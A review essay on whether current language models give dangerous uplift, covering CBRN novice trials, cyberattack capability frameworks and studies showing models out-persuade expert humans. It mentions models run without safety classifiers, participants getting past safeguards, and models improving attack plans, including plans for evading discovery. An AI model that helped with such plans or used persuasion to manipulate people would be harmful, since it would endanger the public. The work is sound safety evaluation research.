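# Do today's language models already have dangerous capabilities? The evidence from persuasion, code analysis and uplift trials

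## What counts as a dangerous capability and as uplift

Language models are computer programs that produce text and code in response to written instructions. People use them to draft letters, explain textbooks and repair software, and the same abilities could help a fraudster, a hacker or someone who wants to build a weapon. A *dangerous capability* is an ability of a model that could contribute substantially to serious harm if people could use it without safeguards. Researchers disagree about whether the models in use in late 2026 have such capabilities, and much of the disagreement is about what a model adds. It may let people do serious harm that they could not otherwise do, or it may mainly make known steps faster and cheaper, which could be just as alarming.

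A harmful answer is the easiest evidence to collect. A tester finds a wording that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse, then publishes the result. This shows a weakness in the model's *safeguards*, the refusals, filters and access limits that restrict what users can get from it. It does not show that anyone has become more dangerous. The same information may already be on Wikipedia, and even a correct answer may be useless to someone who lacks the equipment and practical skill to use it.

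### The demand for a baseline

Researchers began to insist on a comparison because of a dispute over *open-weight* models. Anyone can download the parameters of such a model (the numbers that hold what it has learned) and train its safeguards away. The developer cannot control how people use the copies or call them back. Some researchers warned that open release would help people make bioweapons, break into computers and run scams. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) answered that most of these warnings failed to account for *marginal risk*, the additional risk that society faces because of open models, relative to closed models or older technology such as web search. They pointed out that open models can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet.

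Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences against it. The analyst then asks what risk the models add, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer rests on. Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven published analyses of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They said that none of the six, taken alone, demonstrated an increase in risk, but they did not call the analyses wrong.

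Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to two cases and reached different conclusions. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had long had tools for that job and defenders could use the new ones too. That judgment was about the models of February 2024 and can't be assumed to hold in 2026. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for decades, but open image models let people with no editing skill make them, and there were already victims.

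Public information can still be hard to use when it is scattered across textbooks, papers and forums, in pieces that a beginner cannot judge or fit together. This weakens the argument that the information is already online. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, describes the worry that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn dispersed information into a coherent plan. The way to test this is to compare what people manage with the model and without it.

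### Measuring uplift

*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the best resources they would otherwise have. The *baseline* is a comparison group of similar people who work without the model, usually with internet access.

Take an invented example. A hundred people attempt a task with a search engine and 10 succeed. Another hundred attempt it with a search engine and a language model, and 15 succeed. There are two ordinary ways to state the result:

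- As a difference: 15% − 10% = 5 percentage points. For every hundred people who try, five more succeed.
- As a *risk ratio*: 15% ÷ 10% = 1.5. People with the model succeed one and a half times as often.

Neither number is enough by itself. A rise from 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 has the same risk ratio of 1.5 as the first example, but it adds one success per thousand attempts instead of fifty. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in risk in absolute terms for this reason. It gives the example that if heart attacks and shark attacks each killed 5% more people, heart attacks would account for far more of the extra deaths, because they kill so many more people to begin with. The ratio is also undefined when nobody in the baseline succeeds, which can happen on very hard tasks.

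The people who work without the model form the *control group*. Researchers assign participants to the groups at random, so that differences in talent and effort even out on average and the model is the most likely explanation for any remaining gap. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that some researchers also use "baseline" for the participants' own score before they receive the model. That score is a poor substitute for a control group, since people may do better on a second attempt even without the model. Participants in the control group may also secretly use a model, which shrinks the gap between the groups if the model helps.

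A small trial that finds no significant effect offers little reassurance, because chance can mask a large effect. A *confidence interval* is the range of values that fits the data reasonably well; the usual 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. In the invented example, the interval runs from about −4 to +14 percentage points for the difference and from about 0.7 to 3.2 for the risk ratio. The effect is not statistically significant, but the trial is still compatible with a model that triples the success rate. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval for the difference narrows to roughly 2 to 8 points, leaving little doubt that the model helps.

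The word "uplift" can mislead because it presupposes improvement. A model may make no difference to how well people perform, or may make them perform worse by sending them confidently in the wrong direction. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore prefers the neutral term "treatment effect". "Uplift" is still used in discussions of AI safety, and it is harmless as long as readers remember that it can be zero or negative.

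The choice of baseline matters more than the choice of word. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that studies of CBRN and cyber risks typically compare a model with internet search. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several other baselines, including the world in some earlier year, the company's previous model, and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines that include modern AI systems from those that don't, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which kind they mean.

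The choice of baseline can make a very large difference. Suppose that 10 of 100 people succeed with a search engine alone, and that each of ten successive models adds 2 percentage points to the success rate. Each model looks nearly harmless compared with its predecessor, but the tenth raises the success rate from 10% to 30% compared with the search engine alone. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases go unnoticed and accumulate. A baseline that includes existing models is still useful because it shows a developer what one more release would change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues on these grounds that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely reproduces what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. However, a small increase over existing models does not prove that models in general are safe. The framework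 also acknowledges that most current evaluations still do not systematically measure models against any such baseline.

### Three kinds of help

A success rate does not reveal what kind of help the model gave, and the kind matters for what should worry us.

*Automation of known steps* means that the model does faster or more cheaply what its user could already do or hire someone to do. A spreadsheet helps a bookkeeper in this way, since she could already add the columns on paper. *Skill uplift* lets a person do something that experts could already do but that person could not. For example, a translation app lets a traveller who speaks no Japanese read a lease in Tokyo, as an interpreter could. A *new capability* is something that no person or earlier tool could practically do. Computer weather forecasts are an example, because people doing the calculations by hand would not finish until long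 after the weather had arrived.

Whether a model provides automation or uplift depends on the user as much as on the model. A translation app is automation for a professional interpreter, who can already translate. Likewise, a model that writes working attack code saves an experienced hacker an afternoon, but it gives a *novice*, a person with little or no training in the task, something they could not have had without it.

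In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make a similar distinction for cyberattacks. "Capability uplift" enables more people to launch sophisticated attacks, while "throughput uplift" increases the speed and scale of attacks. They put new threats that autonomous systems could create in a separate category. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of their 50 security challenges, and they concluded that the AI of early 2025 mainly gave attackers speed and scale. That conclusion is long out of date for current models, but the distinction between types of uplift has held up better.

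Automation gives attackers something new wherever labour had limited them, even if they could already do the task. A fraudster who writes 20 well-researched letters a day, of which one in a thousand succeeds, would find a victim every 50 days. With a model that writes 20,000 letters of the same quality a day, he would find 20 victims a day. His success rate per letter would not change, so a trial that measured only that rate would show no uplift, even though the number of victims had grown a thousandfold. Defences sized for the old volume may also fail. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of police forces, which AI-generated child sexual abuse material could overwhelm.

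In computer security, expert labour is scarce. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is code or a procedure that makes use of it. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. An *n-day* is publicly known and usually has a fix, but many users have not installed it. Rodriguez and colleagues note that finding a zero-day can take an expert months, and this expense has kept complex attacks largely in the hands of well-resourced groups. They argue that the primary risk of advanced AI in this field is a collapse in such costs. With an n-day, the attacker has to build a working exploit before users update, and a tool that cuts this work from weeks to hours can let the attacker finish first. A tool could help with either kind of attack without doing anything new to science.

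### From a test score to a harm

People who say that a model is dangerous may be making any of five claims:

1. The model scores well on a test.
2. The model does the task that the test stands for.
3. The model helps a person do the task.
4. Someone has used the model for harm.
5. The harm would not have happened without the model.

Showing that a model can do a real task takes separate evidence from a high test score. A model may score well but fail at the task because the test questions leaked into its training data, or because the test covers only the well-defined part of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, for example, that 90% accuracy on a programming test does not show that a model can build working software.

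A capable model does not necessarily make its user more capable, because people may ask the wrong questions, fail to tell good answers from bad ones, or be able to find the answer without it. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues had non-experts draw up attack plans in all four CBRN domains, some with a pre-release model and some with internet search alone. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones had been made with the model. Depending on the domain, between 19% and 69% of the model-assisted work earned an expert-level rating for the model's instructions, which on their own would have raised concern in all four domains. But the plans improved enough to meet the study's criteria for material uplift, which covered both creating a plan and improving one, only in the radiological domain.

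If a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, the user only has to launch it, so a trial of how well people learn from the model would not measure the danger.

Someone who gets the same help outside a trial still needs the intention, money and materials to cause harm, and risks arrest. Gupta and colleagues could only ask experts to estimate whether the plans would work, because nobody carried them out. Safeguards also matter. After the study, Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, and in follow-up tests the model no longer exceeded the criteria. Developers' policies tie stronger protection to named thresholds of capability, in the hope that criminals can be kept from using what a model is capable of, but there is much less reason for that hope when the model is open-weight.

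Proof that criminals use a model doesn't show that the model increases the risk of harm. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded instances of attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Some of the users were researching vulnerabilities that were already public, which they could often have done with a search engine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes well-documented frauds with cloned voices, including cases in which executives transferred millions, but adds that systematic data on the frequency and severity of such crimes are scarce, which makes it hard to assess how much AI increases the overall risk. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the model, so they have to estimate it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for ransomware attacks on small firms. It first estimates the risk on the assumption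 that attackers gain nothing from AI, and then works out what full use of AI would add, so its result depends on how accurate those estimates are.

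## Trials of novices with and without a model

Researchers can test whether a model helps novices by giving it to only half of them, a comparison that a real crime doesn't allow. The largest experiment of this kind in a physical laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. Using only low-risk materials, they had eight weeks to teach themselves techniques needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading large language models (LLMs) of the time. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported no significant difference between the groups in how many people completed the main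 tasks.

### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited for its uplift trial at Boston-area universities, on social media and at community events, and turned away anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They were new to lab work but knew more science than the average member of the public. All of them took a four-hour course in using language models before anyone knew who would have access to one in the trial.

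An independent statistician then assigned 77 people at random to the group with models and 76 to the group with the internet alone. The random numbers came from a public source, which made tampering easy to detect. The two groups were similar in age, education and laboratory experience.

The baseline was generous, since both groups could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read online forums but not post questions. Active Site blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries for the internet group. It also blocked email and messaging so that nobody could ask a friend. The other group could also use current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two released during the trial. The models ran without *safety classifiers*, the filters developers use to block dangerous requests, so participants may have got more help than an ordinary customer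 would.

Active Site publicly registered its main measure of success before the work began, which guards against picking whichever result looks best afterwards. To succeed, a participant had to complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Someone who fails at any one of these cannot build a virus. The trial also included a warm-up in handling tiny volumes of liquid and a task measuring genetic material. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked.

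After the laboratory work ended, the researchers lowered the threshold for success in producing the virus, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one. They did not yet know who had used a model, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one group.

Blind grading keeps the graders' expectations out of the results. Participants worked under pseudonyms, and two couriers with no part in the analysis collected their samples. The graders received samples from both groups in mixed batches. The participants knew whether they had a chatbot, so those without one may have tried harder or given up sooner.

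The final comparison included everyone the statistician had assigned to a group, even the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions. Leaving them out could skew the results, since people may quit because the model isn't helping them. Four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

### What the novices achieved

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference of −1.4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −9.9 to +6.9, which leaves room for a modest benefit or a modest handicap. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary of the trial, also gives rates for the separate tasks. On four of the five, the group with models did better:

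| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The largest gap was in cell culture (growing cells). If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in their favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit for significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, and that difference was significant. People with models also mastered the task about six days sooner on average. This is decent but not conclusive evidence of a real benefit, because the researchers tested several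 tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it likelier that one result would look significant by luck.

So few people finished the core tasks that Hong and colleagues also pooled the data from all five tasks. For a "typical" task of this kind, they estimated a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% *credible interval* from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true ratio has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the statistical model's assumptions hold. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32. They put the probability that language models help on a typical task at about 85%. However, they devised this analysis after seeing how rare success was, so it is better suited to planning the next trial than to settling whether language models help.

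The benefit of the models is clearer in partial progress. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models reached every step except the final one in assembling DNA. The steps are not independent, because a group that gets more people started tends to stay ahead for several steps. A statistical model that allowed for this put the probability of a benefit between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

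The chat records help explain why early progress did not lead to success. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no better at requesting the right ones.

Between the second and the eighth week, people using the models became less confident that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The heaviest users of the models did not do significantly better at growing cells. This could mean that the models couldn't have helped much more, or that people used them badly. For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of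 a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show a chatbot.

### What the null result can exclude

A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues assumed in their planning that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would give 90% power to detect a gap that wide. Specialists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected lower rates, 12% and 27%. The tasks proved much harder than either estimate implied. There were only nine successes in total, and a trial with so few can detect only a very large effect.

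A rough calculation, not the researchers' own, illustrates the size. It assumes 76 people per group and a true success rate that models raise from 6.6% to 20%.

1. The typical size of chance variation in the difference (its standard error) is √[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 76] ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points.
2. A one-sided test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if it exceeds about 1.645 standard errors.
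3. To clear that line 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. That makes about 2.49 standard errors in all, and 2.49 × 5.4 ≈ 13.4 points.
4. The supposed difference is 20 − 6.6 = 13.4 points, so the trial would have had almost exactly 80% power.

The models would have had to triple the success rate for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the effect. By the same calculation, the trial would have missed a true doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, about 60% of the time. Active Site would have needed about 250 people in each group to detect a doubling with 80% power. The researchers got similar results, calculating 36% power for a doubling of the *odds* (successes divided by failures) and 73% for a tripling, which correspond to success rates of about 12% and 17%.

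The 15-point gain that the forecasters expected lies far outside the confidence interval, as does the gain of nearly 22 points that the researchers had planned for. The interval does include a doubling of the success rate, no change, and a slight decrease. It is therefore fair to say that models did not greatly help these novices, but the trial does not show that models give novices no help.

The trial also covered only part of what a real attacker would face. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and set the tasks separately, so even the nine people who succeeded had not shown that they could complete a whole project alone. On the other hand, they had at most 156 hours and could not study at home, while a determined person could spend a year on it.

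### Computer-based tasks gave a different answer

A second study, released the same month by the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, seemed to point the other way. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems that they could solve at a computer ("in silico"). Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered difficult written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically took on one long task each, either with models or without. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

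Averaged over eight sets of tasks, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that contrasts the two studies, repeats the figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 5 right answers to 95 wrong ones, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, roughly three and a half times the starting rate. The effect is still large, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, the value that would mean no benefit.

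On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without models scored 22.2%. Novices with models also beat the experts on questions about human pathogens, though not on molecular biology. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison is weak evidence of who understands more biology. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49.2% and the novices using them scored 25.3%.

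Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. This is limited evidence that the safeguards were easy to get past, because people may not mention a refusal and a hard exam question may never trigger one.

The study was also small, and the ten people who answered most of the written questions switched between conditions in a fixed pattern rather than at random. Some participants, though novices in biology, had experience testing language models and so were practiced at getting answers from them. A few found test questions published in full online. These weaknesses don't seem enough to account for a threefold gain, but they make the exact size of the effect unreliable.

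### Why the two results differ

The laboratory trial probably didn't miss a similar effect by chance. If models had multiplied the odds by 4.16 there too, the share of people completing the core tasks would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, and even this small trial would probably have detected that. Something about the tasks must have affected the results.

Hands-on skill is the most obvious explanation, but it doesn't fit the results neatly. Keeping a cell culture free of contamination, or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is hard to learn from text, and the popularity of YouTube suggests that the novices wanted to see the work done. But growing cells was expected to be the task that depended most on *tacit knowledge*, which people pick up through practice and demonstration. More than half of the novices managed it without any model, and it was also the task where the models seemed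 to help most.

The models' mistakes explain more. Assembling DNA depended heavily on choosing the right pieces and materials. A language model might be expected to solve that kind of problem, but the models often got it wrong. Acting on a wrong answer in a laboratory can waste days of work, whereas a wrong answer on a written test loses only one question. A novice who sees only that the experiment has failed may not know whether the instructions or their own technique was at fault. An expert would be more likely to spot the bad advice before acting on it.

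The two studies also defined success differently. Zhang and colleagues averaged scores over many questions, so every question on which a model helped raised the average. To succeed in the laboratory trial, a person had to complete all three core tasks. Someone who learned to grow cells with a model's help still failed if she could not assemble DNA, and fewer than one in five people in either group could do that. Moreover, a participant at a computer can copy out the model's answer, in which case her score reflects the model's ability as much as her own, whereas a participant in the laboratory has to grow the cells herself.

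Uplift also depends on what other help novices have. In one of the Scale AI and SecureBio tasks, a long virology problem, both groups of novices received the scientific paper that contained the key method. The models' advantage disappeared. Novices without them scored 58.2% and novices with them 53.4%, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because novices no longer had to search for the method, only to read about it. That is plausible, though model refusals and an accidental omission in the instructions also affected the task. If they are right, much of the uplift on computer-based tasks comes from help with finding and assembling information, and it will be largest where good guides are scarce.

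### Creating a plan and improving one

In the Amazon study of attack planning, Gupta and colleagues distinguished two kinds of uplift, which neither of these trials did. *Generative* uplift is a model's help in writing a new plan, and *revisionist* uplift is its help in improving an existing one. One group planned with the model from the start. A second planned with internet search alone. A third also planned without the model on the first day, but returned on a second day to revise its plans with the model. The researchers measured generative uplift by comparing the first group's plans with all the plans written without the model, and revisionist uplift by comparing the third group's plans before and after revision.

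A gain counted as material if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, for both creating and improving plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and their clearest gain was in technical quality when people wrote them from scratch with the model. In the chemical domain, the model did not improve the science, but it did help people improve the practical side of existing plans, such as avoiding discovery. In at least one domain, the model's effects on creating and improving plans ran in opposite directions. A trial that measured only one of these effects could therefore lead researchers to judge a model harmless or harmful when measuring the other would have supported the opposite conclusion.

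The measure of improvement is seriously flawed because no group revised its plans on the second day without the model. Any gain therefore mixes the model's help with the benefit of four more hours' work and a night's sleep. The comparison of newly created plans is sounder, but weaker than the one in the laboratory trial. Gupta and colleagues call their study randomised, but the only assignment method they describe is an attempt to balance the groups by experience with language models.

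Grades given to plans are also a less objective outcome than living cells. Judging the same biological plans made with the model, technical specialists put the average chance of delivering the weapon at 7%, while specialists in terrorism and security put it at 25%. Averaging the grades of several experts reduces the noise but doesn't show which group was right.

### Are novices the right people to test?

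All three studies concentrate on people with little training, and there is a good argument that this is the wrong group to test. A novice who wants to build a biological weapon faces many obstacles, and he will still fail if a model removes only half of them. A trained biologist may face only one, and she can ask the model better questions, recognise a wrong answer and carry out a correct one. A model might therefore make experts dangerous well before it makes novices dangerous, in which case novice trials would give the warning too late. The same applies to experts in neighbouring fields, who may use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes.

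The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. In a study that OpenAI published in 2024, 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about creating biological threats, with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. In a table of earlier trials, Gupta and colleagues describe this uplift as mild at most, and not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The table also includes a 2024 trial in which Anthropic found no significant uplift among 30 experts. In the laboratory trial, prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much the models helped with growing cells, but this doesn't settle the question because hardly any participants had much experience.

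More recent results look stronger. In 2026 Anthropic reported a trial in which 33 biologists at PhD level worked on catastrophic biological scenarios, some with models and some with the internet alone. Those with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, earned an average of 64% of the available marks, significantly more than the 37% earned by those with the internet alone. Even the best plans were not fully workable. This was a small written exercise run by the model's own developer, so it needs to be repeated independently, but the gain was much larger than in the expert trials of 2024.

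Gupta and colleagues argue for leaving experts out because experts can already plan such attacks. Including them, they say, would confuse existing ability with the model's contribution and inflate the measured effect. This objection fails if the experts have a proper control group, because both groups then have that existing ability.

Their better reason for testing novices is that most developers' safety policies are based on whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, and experts are not in that group. There are also far more novices than experts, so a small rise in novices' ability could add more potential attackers than a large rise among specialists. These points justify testing novices but not ignoring experts, particularly if "expert" covers everyone from a weapons specialist to a biologist who has never worked with viruses. A more sensible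 design would recruit people at several levels of skill and compare those with and without the model at each level. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which tests how well language models operate specialised AI tools for designing proteins, proposes such a comparison for novices, skilled researchers without computational experience, and domain experts who do not know the tools, though this was still a proposal as of September 2026.

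### Trials with newer models

No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published. This is a large gap because the models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old, and their mistakes in assembling DNA were a main obstacle. Hong and colleagues point out that specialised biology systems released since the trial make fewer of these mistakes. If current models have overcome the problem, the share of novices who complete the core tasks could be well above 5%. A 2025 Anthropic trial of Claude models suggests that results can change quickly from one model to the next. In the table by Gupta and colleagues, people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the control group, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well. Each group had only eight to ten people, so much of the difference could be chance.

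Trials are too slow to keep up with new models. A member of the Active Site team, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million. Four new leading models came out while it was running. He thinks finding skilled staff is harder than finding money, and he proposes large trials about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. This schedule would work for a model that stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can tighten the safeguards if a later trial raises concerns, but not for an open-weight model, which nobody can recall after its release.

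Even a trial run promptly may underestimate what a model makes possible. Participants have weeks to learn to use the model, while people outside the trial have months, and other companies may build tools that make it easier to use. The METR post warns against relying on trials alone for this reason. The Active Site result will still be valuable to whoever runs the next trial. Specialists had disagreed widely about what a novice could do in a laboratory with only the internet, and they now have a measured figure, which is lower than most of them expected.

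No controlled trial comparing people with and without a 2026 model appears to have been published for security tasks either. Researchers in that field mostly test what models can do by themselves, as Google DeepMind did with its 50 security challenges. Such tests do not measure how much further a beginner or a professional would get with the model's help.

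## Persuasion in conversation

Persuasion researchers also let the model work alone, but they give human persuaders the same test as a baseline. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison so far, and was supported by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Across four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people, language models were more persuasive than every group of humans they were compared with, including world championship debaters and professional fundraisers.

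### How a persuasion experiment works

A participant first rates her agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Software then randomly pairs her with a model that argues for the statement, a person who argues for it, or a model that chats about something neutral. After the conversation, she rates her agreement again.

Suppose people who talk to the persuasive model move from an average of 45 to 60, people who talk to a human persuader move from 45 to 54, and people in the neutral chat move from 45 to 47. The last change isn't due to persuasion, as people may answer differently when they see a question twice. Subtracting it from the other two gives an effect of 15 − 2 = 13 percentage points for the model and 9 − 2 = 7 for the human, so the model's effect is 6 points larger.

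An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, so Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many people changed sides. Of the participants who opposed a statement at the start, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The first three experiments used ten statements about British policy. Participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and nobody told them whether their partner was human. Each conversation lasted two to ten rounds of messages. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and were told to argue from facts and evidence. About 5% of participants left without giving a second rating, and in two experiments the human groups lost slightly more people than the others. The models still led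 when the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about the people who had left.

### The lead over skilled humans

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Model's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | Prolific users, not selected for skill | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship competitors | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | Elite debaters who had trained against the model | 4.1 |
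| Professional canvassers | Staff of a UK firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

The experts could research the issues in advance and competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the statements a week early. They moved opinion by 6.9 points, a little over half of what the models achieved in the same experiment. The debaters later got a coaching tool that let them practise against the model, review their own results and see what the model would have written at key moments, but they still lost to it.

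Surprisingly, the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, who had no professional experience. The canvassers had probably learned to persuade people by speaking to them, and a friendly voice doesn't help in a typed chat.

In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, on their partner's values or on listening than on facts. The models still led by 6.0 points in those conversations, so being made to argue like a machine does not explain why the humans lost.

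A group average could hide a few exceptional individuals, but Hackenburg and colleagues found nobody who beat the models. They estimated that persuaders within a group typically differed by less than one point. The evidence is weaker for the debaters, who held only about 18 conversations each. Their data were too noisy to measure how much they differed from one another, so the researchers used an estimate from all the groups combined. They acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, similarly distinguishes ordinary professionals from the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion.

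When judges scored the quality of its arguments, a model did less well than these results might suggest. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, won 51.2% of its formal debates against 20 experienced debaters and ranked sixth of 21. The model was older, which may explain some of the difference, but the measure was also different, since a judge can rate a speech highly without changing her mind.

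### Speed, length and the number of claims

The models wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether these differences explained the models' lead, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants a model that had to match the debaters' message length and reply time.

Delaying the replies was easy, but the models did not keep reliably to a word limit. The researchers therefore reset the limit every day:

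target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations completed. If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first half of the experiment, the target for the second half is (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words. The slowed model ended up averaging 55 words per message, with a delay of 92 seconds.

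The slow version was 4.2 points less persuasive than the same models at full speed. Coached debaters had trailed the full-speed models by 4.1 points, so the models' lead over them disappeared. Because participants were randomly assigned the fast or the slow version, this is strong evidence that the lead came from speed and length, or from something that changed along with them.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the crucial factor is the number of checkable factual claims. The unrestricted models made about 37 such claims per conversation and the slowed model about 12. Participants who talked to the slowed model rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned nearly 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only about half as much.

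The researchers also compared the average number of claims with the average persuasive effect in 13 conditions, each a different kind of human or model persuader. The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in the effect. The relationship was just as strong among humans alone and among models alone, which would probably not be the case if models were wordier but more persuasive for some unrelated reason. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between models and humans.

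This supports the claim-count account but does not prove it, because nobody varied the number of claims by itself. The slowed model also wrote less, kept people waiting and struck them as more human, and any of these could have changed how persuasive it was. The 13 conditions also differed in more than the number of claims. A persuader who knows more facts may also be better at answering objections, so the effect of better answers could be mistaken for the effect of more facts. However, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. A cleaner test would vary only the number of claims and keep length and speed the same.

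The 89% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because it describes differences between 13 averages, each based on hundreds of conversations. It therefore leaves out almost everything that makes one person easier to persuade than another.

Even if claims cause the effect, it isn't clear why. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. People may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

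### Model size, training and personal data

The claim-count account comes from an earlier and larger set of experiments, published in *Science*. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes one model more persuasive than another. In the experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political statements. There were no human persuaders.

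Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. The leading models of the time moved opinion by 10.6 points, so if this trend held, a model trained with a hundred times as much computation would move it by about 13.8.

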